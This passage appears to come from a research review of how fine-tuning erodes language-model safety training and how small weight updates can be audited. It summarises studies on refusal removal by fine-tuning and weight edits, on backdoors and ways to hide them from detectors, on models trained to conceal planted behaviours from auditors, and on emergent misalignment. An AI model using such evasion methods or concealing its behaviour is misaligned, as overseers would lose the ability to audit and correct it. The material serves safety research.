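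The next table shows how LoX affected attack success rates after fine-tuning for the model aligned with 65,600 examples. SafeInst is an existing defence that mixes a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
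| Ten examples teaching obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

The last row is the most interesting because recovery training gave little protection against this kind of attack. Constraining the first tokens works only if the attacker cooperates, but LoX is already in the weights when the attacker receives them. LoX also did much better here than SafeInst, which a malicious user would leave out anyway.

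LoX worked less well elsewhere. On the Llama model aligned with 22,500 examples, it raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral-7B, it barely helped against fine-tuning on Alpaca, where attacks still succeeded at least 66% of the time. In longer fine-tuning on GSM8K, at the higher of two learning rates tested, the model with LoX did no better than the undefended model after one or six passes through the data, and worse after two. Larger values of α also made models produce nonsense, which limits how far developers can strengthen the update.

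To explain the successes, Perin and colleagues measured safety at many points around the aligned model in weight space. The ordinary aligned model was close to a boundary beyond which attacks succeeded, and LoX moved it to a broad region where they failed. If this is right, safety training is fragile partly because it stops soon after the model becomes safe, not only because the update has few directions.

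Developers can also try to stop fine-tuning from changing the parts of a model that matter for safety. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) identified those parts by pruning, which means deleting units and measuring what the model loses. They sorted neurons and input channels into those that serve only safety, only usefulness, or both, and those that are redundant. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, deleting the 1.3% of units classed as serving only safety raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, while average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. They report that freezing 7.5% of the model's components during fine-tuning let it learn new tasks and keep its safety.

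Their own results suggest that the categories overlap. When they deleted the units that supposedly served only usefulness, the attack success rate also rose, to 48%, although the deletion damaged the model so badly that the comparison is rough. Freezing units, like constraining the first tokens, offers no protection once people can download the weights and fine-tune them.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

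If safety had its own directions in the space of weights, a company could filter every customer's fine-tuning update, removing the part along those directions and keeping the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this idea in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. Like Perin and colleagues, they took the difference between aligned and base weights and ranked its directions by strength. They repeated the analysis with models fine-tuned only on safe answers.

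They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest directions. This generally preserved more of the improvement in mathematics than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harmfulness. Updates in the strongest directions therefore seem to have a large effect whatever their purpose. The difference in harmfulness was small in some models. When they kept three quarters of the directions in Llama-3.2 1B, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 with the strongest directions and about 3.55 with random ones.

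The more practical test used a dataset that was one-fifth harmful. Removing the part of the update in the strongest directions reduced the model's harmfulness but also lowered its mathematics score. Compared with removing random directions, it lowered the score more and did not reduce harmfulness any further. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates from safety training, harmful training and useful training. The overlap between the safety and harmful updates was never the largest of the three pairs and was sometimes the smallest, even though these two might be expected to act on the same directions with opposite effects. The researchers conclude that filters based on such directions face fundamental limits.

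The two papers tested different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict LoX. LoX strengthens a safety update along a few directions and doesn't require those directions to be exclusive to safety. Perin and colleagues also used six directions, while the smallest set that Ponkshe and colleagues tested would contain 40 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. A filter on the top six might work better, but neither paper shows that it would.

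Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) add evidence that safety is concentrated in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights in different directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49.1% of the total sensitivity across the top 64, compared with 27.1% for correct answers to science questions. Part of this difference may arise because refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, so the gradients used to measure sensitivity would tend to point the same way.

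Even taken at face value, the finding is compatible with that of Ponkshe and colleagues, because refusals can depend heavily on a few directions that mathematics and other tasks also use. In that case, a small update could install safety, but ordinary fine-tuning would often disturb it, and a filter that protected it would also block useful learning.

### When further training overrides the change

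Guo and colleagues measured how much ordinary fine-tuning disturbs refusals. They took the Llama-3.1-8B chat model and two copies of it with additional safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned each of the three models on harmless instructions from Alpaca, training either all the weights or a LoRA adapter. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
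|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 more safety examples | 0.0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 more safety examples | 0.0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The model trained on 256 extra safety examples had a perfect score on the safety test before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was less safe than the original in every column. The extra training improved the test score but did not make the behaviour more durable. The pattern was less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B, where a LoRA adapter trained on 100 examples left all three versions with rates below 5%.

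Full fine-tuning also reduced general ability, although Guo and colleagues describe the damage as specific to safety. After 100 examples, the original Llama model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, compared with 68.2% when LoRA was used. Part of the collapse in refusals may therefore come from aggressive training settings rather than any special fragility of safety. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did not prevent the collapse, since attacks on the Llama versions still succeeded more than half the time.

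The fine-tuned model retained the ability to refuse. When Guo and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer into token scores, the scores for refusing words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for complying words rose higher. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the routing from recognising harm to refusing. As a test, they copied the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final hidden state almost completely determines the next token. Copying it should therefore restore the preference wherever the damage occurred.

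The recovery results support their account better. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with words such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, without changing any weights. This supports the argument that developers can reinstall shallow safety training with little effort when they need to. Guo and colleagues found that general benchmark scores mostly held up after the repair, but those benchmarks do not test whether the repaired models had started refusing harmless requests.

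Instead of training an adapter, a developer can write a steering vector's effect directly into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied whether such edits survive further training in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their edits removed refusal:

W′ = W − a · ddᵀW

Here d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and a sets how much of it to remove. Applying the edit to the matrices that write to the hidden states cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. After about 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the rate was back up to 61%. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, it was 7%.

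The refusals returned even though further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. The models had evidently learned another way to refuse, although Glass and colleagues did not trace how. They estimate that refusals made up about 0.1% of the supervised dataset, which was apparently enough to bring the behaviour back. The reinforcement learning also penalised harmful answers, but a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training methods, because the datasets and settings also differed.

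The same supervised training left unedited models refusing 94% of harmful requests on average, whereas Guo and colleagues found that refusal collapsed after fine-tuning on Alpaca data that contained no refusals. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together with SafeInst they suggest that a very small share of refusals in the fine-tuning data can determine whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests.

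Glass and colleagues tested an edit that removed safety behaviour, and another that made answers shorter, but none that installed safety. Refusal may have come back easily because the models had already learned it. A newly installed behaviour might not recover in the same way if training weakened it. It seems just as possible that fine-tuning could teach a model to comply by some route that a safety edit does not block. Freezing safety-critical units would not rule this out, because other parts of the model can still change. Finding a safety edit intact in the weights is therefore weak evidence that it still works, and Glass and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour again after any further training.

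## Auditing a small update

One argument for small updates is that developers can check them more easily, but "checking" can mean inspecting, testing or verifying. Inspecting means reading the change to work out what it does. Testing means running the changed model on chosen inputs and judging its answers. Verifying means showing that a property holds for every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has tried.

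### Reading a rank-1 adapter

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tried to interpret an entire small update. They trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter for the chat model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at reasoning problems. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model but achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

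| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME result is the least certain because that test has only 30 problems. The model solved 7 of them before training, 15 with the adapter and 18 after full fine-tuning.

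The adapter still contains millions of numbers, so Ward and colleagues studied its activity instead of its weights. With a rank-1 adapter, a weight matrix that receives the vector x produces

W′x = Wx + γA(Bx)

B is a single row, so Bx is one number, which measures how well the input matches the pattern stored in B. The adapter then adds the direction A, scaled by that number. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so 448 numbers describe everything the adapter detects at a given token.

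Ward and colleagues interpreted each of the 448 by collecting the 64 passages in which it was most active and having GPT-5-mini describe what they had in common in at most ten words. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they begin to reconsider. Another responded to single-letter variables in mathematics. GPT-5-mini also rated how well each description fitted its examples. When the researchers repeated the process for a sample of feed-forward (MLP) neurons in the original model, about the same share of descriptions got the top rating.

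This is what they mean by calling the adapter as interpretable as MLP neurons, and it is a modest standard. Only 22% of the adapter's activations got the top rating. The model that wrote the descriptions also assigned the ratings, which covered only the strongest examples.

The researchers got clearer results from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the adapter's 448 activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% got the top rating, and the rest were less clear. This method therefore required more than four times as many descriptions as the adapter has activations.

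The descriptions also concern what the adapter responds to, while an auditor mainly wants to know what it makes the model do. Removing all the adapter's feed-forward parts hurt performance badly, but when Ward and colleagues steered the model along individual adapter directions, the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to keep backtracking in its reasoning. A rank-1 refusal adapter like Xue and Mirzasoleiman's might be easier to interpret, since refusals vary less than reasoning does, but Ward and colleagues' experiment covered only reasoning.

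### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare them directly, however large the update. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) makes this comparison for 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts or giving bad medical advice.

Researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's hidden state at the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the difference over all the texts. They then converted these averages into tokens and also used them as steering vectors. Although the web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the results often revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts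 about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary", and steering made it answer a request for a joke with text about baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. A grader with access to the answer scored the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Information given to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
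|---|---|---|
| Comparison results and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Comparison results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The comparison was clearly more useful than extra questions. However, a grade of 2 was easy to reach. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could get a 2 by saying the training was about medicine, without identifying the advice as bad.

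The traces mostly disappeared when the training data also contained ordinary text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by favouring baking in every context, and mixed data removes that advantage. The models still learned the false facts from mixed data, though one of the three learned them noticeably less well. A developer can therefore install a behaviour without leaving much of this kind of trace, even without meaning to hide it.

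Broad chat training also left little or no trace. This matters for safety training because it is usually part of a broad mixture of post-training data. The high success rates come from models that were unusually easy to audit.

Comparing the models' outputs works better when the training documents are mixed with ordinary texts. Kocher, West and colleagues (*Diff Mining*, 2026) compared the scores the two models give each possible next token. At 30 positions in each of about 1,000 ordinary texts, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared on the lists. This revealed more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture they tried, up to two ordinary texts per training document. The method can detect small changes in the scores of unlikely tokens, even though such changes would rarely affect what the model writes.

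Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about which answers AI training rewards. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. One pass found tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that recipes score better when they include chocolate. But an auditor who sees only the word "chocolate" has to guess what the model believes about it. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

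### Changes in the weights and ways to hide them

A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, may leave no trace on ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, therefore start from the weights. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and find the 40 strongest directions of the difference in each layer. While the model runs, they record how closely its hidden states align with each direction on normal traffic, and flag any new input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

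Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, each trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs. For the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged only 66.7%. They attribute this to trigger words that were common in normal traffic, such as "OpenAI", and report much better results with other triggers. On three models trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that subject.

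These detection rates are for a running monitor, which can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. To audit a model in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that aligned most and least with each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then tested the models on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The test confirmed what the descriptions had suggested about Qwen, but no one could have predicted from the counts that OLMo would use emoji more often than Llama. This kind of audit also cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

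In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared all three approaches on the same models. They trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, one of which made the model bring up whales after a trigger string. They then checked how highly each method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". Their best method took the strongest directions of the weight difference and estimated how the later layers of the original model would transform each one. It ranked such a word among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result does not show how often the method would detect an unknown backdoor.

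In half of the settings, the researchers had trained the model with a penalty for differing from the original on prompts without the trigger. The penalty pushed the telltale words far down the lists from methods that compare hidden states or outputs, but barely affected the best weight-based method. Other tricks hide the change from weight-based methods instead. For example, reordering the neurons in a feed-forward network, along with the weights that connect to them, makes the weight difference large in every direction without changing what the model does. Comparisons of hidden states and outputs still work in that case, but no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

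Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked it just as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. A high rank is therefore evidence that the model learned to recognise the trigger, but not that it has a backdoor. Earlier evaluations of such methods lacked these controls, so some apparent successes may have the same explanation.

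### Searching for planted behaviours

An auditor has to turn such clues into a correct conclusion. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how often auditors succeed. They used rank-64 LoRA adapters to give each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained a second adapter for each model so that it would not admit to the behaviour.

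The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the model and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
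| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, with another model writing the prompts. Tools that examine hidden states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four points. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

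Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had installed the behaviour. The success rate across all tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although every model had received its behaviour through an adapter of the same rank. So a small update does not guarantee an easy audit. However, the tools examined only the finished model, and the agent never saw the adapters or compared the model with the original, so the benchmark does not directly test reading the update. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely.

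### Side effects of steering

A steering vector can have unintended effects even though it is about as small and localised as a change to a model can be. Developers know exactly what they add and where, and usually which trait they want to strengthen.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. None of the traits was explicitly about refusing. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points for plain harmful requests, but often exceeded 30 when the requests included a simple jailbreak.

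The names of the traits were poor predictors of these effects. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems, for example, made models safer. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely the steering vector aligns with the model's refusal direction, was a much better predictor. Under one of the jailbreaks, it explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, though almost none in the smallest. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction weakened safety. An auditor could therefore have predicted much of the danger without testing any answers, but would have needed to compare the vector with the refusal direction inside the original model.

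Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to remove the harmful part of a steering vector v. They search for a direction r of length 1 and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v* = v − (r · v)r

They then scale v* back to the original length. The search is for an r that restores refusals of harmful requests, with limits on how much r may change the intended effect or increase refusals of harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates averaged across three traits and seven kinds of attack.

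| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from v | Learned direction removed from v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the usual refusal direction helped only a little, while removing the learned direction brought attack success close to or below its original level. The intended effects mostly remained, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most a few points. One of the three traits was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which a developer might well want to strengthen for safety. On Llama, steering toward corrigibility had raised attack success by about 18 points, and the corrected vector reduced that increase to under two points.

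To test whether different vectors share a harmful part, Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that was not used in the search. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points, and the correction reduced that increase to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's. The vectors therefore share the harmful part to some extent, but each new vector seems to need its own correction. The original sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so this test is weak evidence of whether the correction preserves a strong effect.

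The term "separable" also needs some qualification. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits from the search on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. The clean separation therefore depends on measuring whatever one wants to protect, and unmeasured side effects could remain.

### Limits of auditing only the change

As steering illustrates, a change can be hard to interpret on its own because its effect depends on the rest of the model. Anyone can read the thirteen numbers in Morris and colleagues' mathematics update, but the same numbers would change the model differently if the random matrices were different. Petrowitsch and colleagues similarly found that weight differences became easier to read in all 12 settings once they accounted for how the original model's later layers would transform those differences. A small update leaves less to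 inspect, but an auditor may still need to understand much of the model to know what the update does.

A small update has one advantage for an auditor. If the original weights are frozen, every difference in behaviour must come from the adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Developers can also compare files to verify that a deployed adapter is the one the auditors examined and that no other weight has changed. These guarantees concern the model's identity and are useful when many people share and modify models.

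Verifying behaviour is much harder, and none of these experiments did it. Inspection has produced useful leads, mostly about narrow behaviours that researchers had planted, and tests have confirmed some of those leads. But a clean inspection can't guarantee that a model will refuse every request for help with a poison. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, so no detector can catch them all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) acknowledges that even a clear difference between a base model and its chat version cannot establish anyone's intent.

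The most serious limit of comparing a model before and after training is that the comparison misses any tendency that is equally strong in both versions. In Qi and colleagues' chat models, for example, a comparison with the base models would correctly find a large change in the first few tokens of a harmful answer and little change after them, but the danger lay in the part that had hardly changed. The shallower the safety training, the more of the model's behaviour such an audit leaves out.

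Auditors therefore also have to examine the whole model, as the agents in *AuditBench* did. They can also use a small update as a probe. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a limited share of a model's parameters toward a suspected behaviour and treats the speed of learning as a sign of whether the behaviour was already there. The share of parameters was critical for reliable results. This method can detect behaviours that nobody trained into the model, but only if the auditor already suspects them.

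## What a small update does to a model's underlying tendencies

Critics of shallow safety training assume that the tendencies a model acquires in pretraining persist after post-training. Some experiments support this, finding that post-training leaves much of a model unchanged and that further training quickly reverses the changes it does make. But other experiments show that a tiny update can change how a model behaves on almost any subject, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small updates leave tendencies intact.

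### Moving back toward pretraining

According to the theory of elasticity, further training does the most damage to what a model learned from small datasets. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues tested two predictions based on this theory.

The first prediction, which the researchers call resistance, is that moving a model back to an earlier state should be easier than moving it forward. They fine-tuned base models in three equal stages and saved a copy after each. Then they trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Across three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of copies, the training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on general instructions,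 it was 0.159 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

This is weak evidence for resistance. The two losses in each pair come from different texts, and the earlier copies' answers may be easier to predict. Every copy had also received some fine-tuning, so no run returned a model to its base state.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more safety training has a larger drop in its safety score when someone trains it in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were back near their pretraining behaviour.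 They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews.

However, training on unsafe answers directly teaches a model to be unsafe, so it could become unsafe without reverting to earlier tendencies. Neutral data would be a better test, and Perin and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they fine-tuned on school mathematics: the model trained on more safety data kept more of its safety. The rebound experiment therefore shows that a little opposing data can quickly undo safety training, but it provides less evidence about where the model goes afterwards.

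### What post-training preserves

A more direct approach is to compare the internals of base and post-trained models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

One study used activation patching to find where a model stores facts. It copied hidden states from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a false one about Seattle, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "TRUE". The locations that affected the answer were nearly the same in the Llama base and chat models, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Hidden states copied from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but those copied from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

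Du and colleagues also computed a truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction worked about as well on the chat model as one built from the chat model's own. On statements about cities, their accuracies were 95.9% and 94.7%, respectively, and on all six datasets they were within four percentage points of each other.

The refusal direction did change. The table shows how often two post-trained versions of Llama refused harmful requests when the researchers erased a refusal direction, and harmless requests when they added one. The fine-tuned version had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

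| Model and requests | No change | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, harmful (direction erased) | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Chat model, harmless (direction added) | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned version, harmful (direction erased) | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned version, harmless (direction added) | 1% | 100% | 85% |

The base model's direction had little effect on the chat model, so Du and colleagues conclude that it transfers poorly. In the last row, however, the same direction made the fine-tuned version refuse most harmless requests. They also cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction worked in its base model. Post-training may therefore have strengthened and redirected something the base model could already represent.

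These results are good evidence that knowledge survives post-training, but not that tendencies do. Of the things Du and colleagues traced to a direction, refusal is the closest to a tendency, and it changed the most.

### Preference training as a steering vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues make a stronger claim in *D-STEER* (2025) about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. They argue that DPO teaches models how to behave, not what to believe, because it only adds a steering vector.

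Their argument starts from the way a model scores tokens. The score of a token is the dot product of the final hidden state h with a vector e that belongs to the token. The difference between the scores of a preferred token w and a rejected token l is therefore

h · (e_w − e_l)

Training that increases this difference pushes h in the direction e_w − e_l. But this direction differs for each pair of tokens, so the algebra alone does not establish that training adds one vector overall, and that part of the claim depends on experiments.

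Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and measured how its final hidden states shifted on new prompts. The shift for each prompt pointed in nearly the same direction as the average shift, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The strongest direction was typically more than ten times as strong as the next. When they subtracted the average shift, the model behaved almost like the base model again.

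Like Guo and colleagues' copying of final hidden states, this last result is weaker evidence than it seems. If every prompt produces nearly the same shift, subtracting that shift has to restore the old behaviour. None of the experiments measured beliefs. Du and colleagues' work suggests that post-training may leave a model's representation of what is true unchanged simply because that representation was already good enough.

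Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that the neurons known to promote toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Many small shifts can add up to one direction, so this finding and the earlier one can both be right. *Alignment may be localized*, a small independent study, also found that a few directions carried most of the effect of preference training, but located them in the middle layers, while Raina and colleagues found the strongest concentration in the upper layers.

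Only some low-rank updates act like steering. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* analyses a simplified attention layer and distinguishes updates to the matrices that write information into the hidden state from updates to those that determine which earlier tokens the layer attends to. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah et al. (2026) conclude that steering vectors have meaningful limits as a general way to match people's preferences. If preference training were equivalent to adding a steering vector, steering would probably replace it more easily.

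Even if Raina and colleagues are right about the vector, the model's tendencies may still have changed. A vector added to every hidden state affects every answer, and its effect could be very broad.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

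The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so what the code implied about its author seems to have mattered more than the code itself. But the course framing may not reduce misalignment in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two datasets, the course version produced slightly more misalignment, at 4.5% to 8.0% compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the version without the course framing.

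*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these subjects, but not after training on correct answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

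Health advice caused some misalignment when only a quarter of the training data was wrong, while insecure code had to make up three-quarters of the data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. However, flawed data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the model was also becoming incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned. Most of the evidence therefore comes from data that researchers generated to be wrong.

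*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour on many subjects depends on the same few directions inside the model. If narrow training weakens those directions, safety erodes on all of those subjects and the old tendencies come back. This explanation would fit the argument that shallow safety training is a liability.

Erosion of safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because losing that training is different from acquiring a tendency to do harm. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, adding a vector associated with harmful code made a model's answers to unrelated questions much more harmful, while a vector that only suppressed refusals had a far smaller effect.

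### How small the update can be

The updates that cause emergent misalignment can be extremely small. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. For a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix, such an adapter would hold 10,240 numbers, less than a millionth of the parameter count of a 14-billion-parameter model. Across the adapters Turner's team tried, models of that size gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports the same effect in a 32-billion-parameter model after changing only one layer.

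Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that different misaligned models share a direction in their activations. They computed it from misaligned and aligned answers, much as others compute a refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from several other misaligned models trained on different data made them behave better.

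The shared structure extends to individual attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked the heads by how strongly they pushed the hidden state toward misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. The table shows the effect of replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model.

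| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates are imprecise because they come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Much of the misalignment from medical advice also remained. Still, in the other two copies, a few heads accounted for most of a very general change in behaviour.

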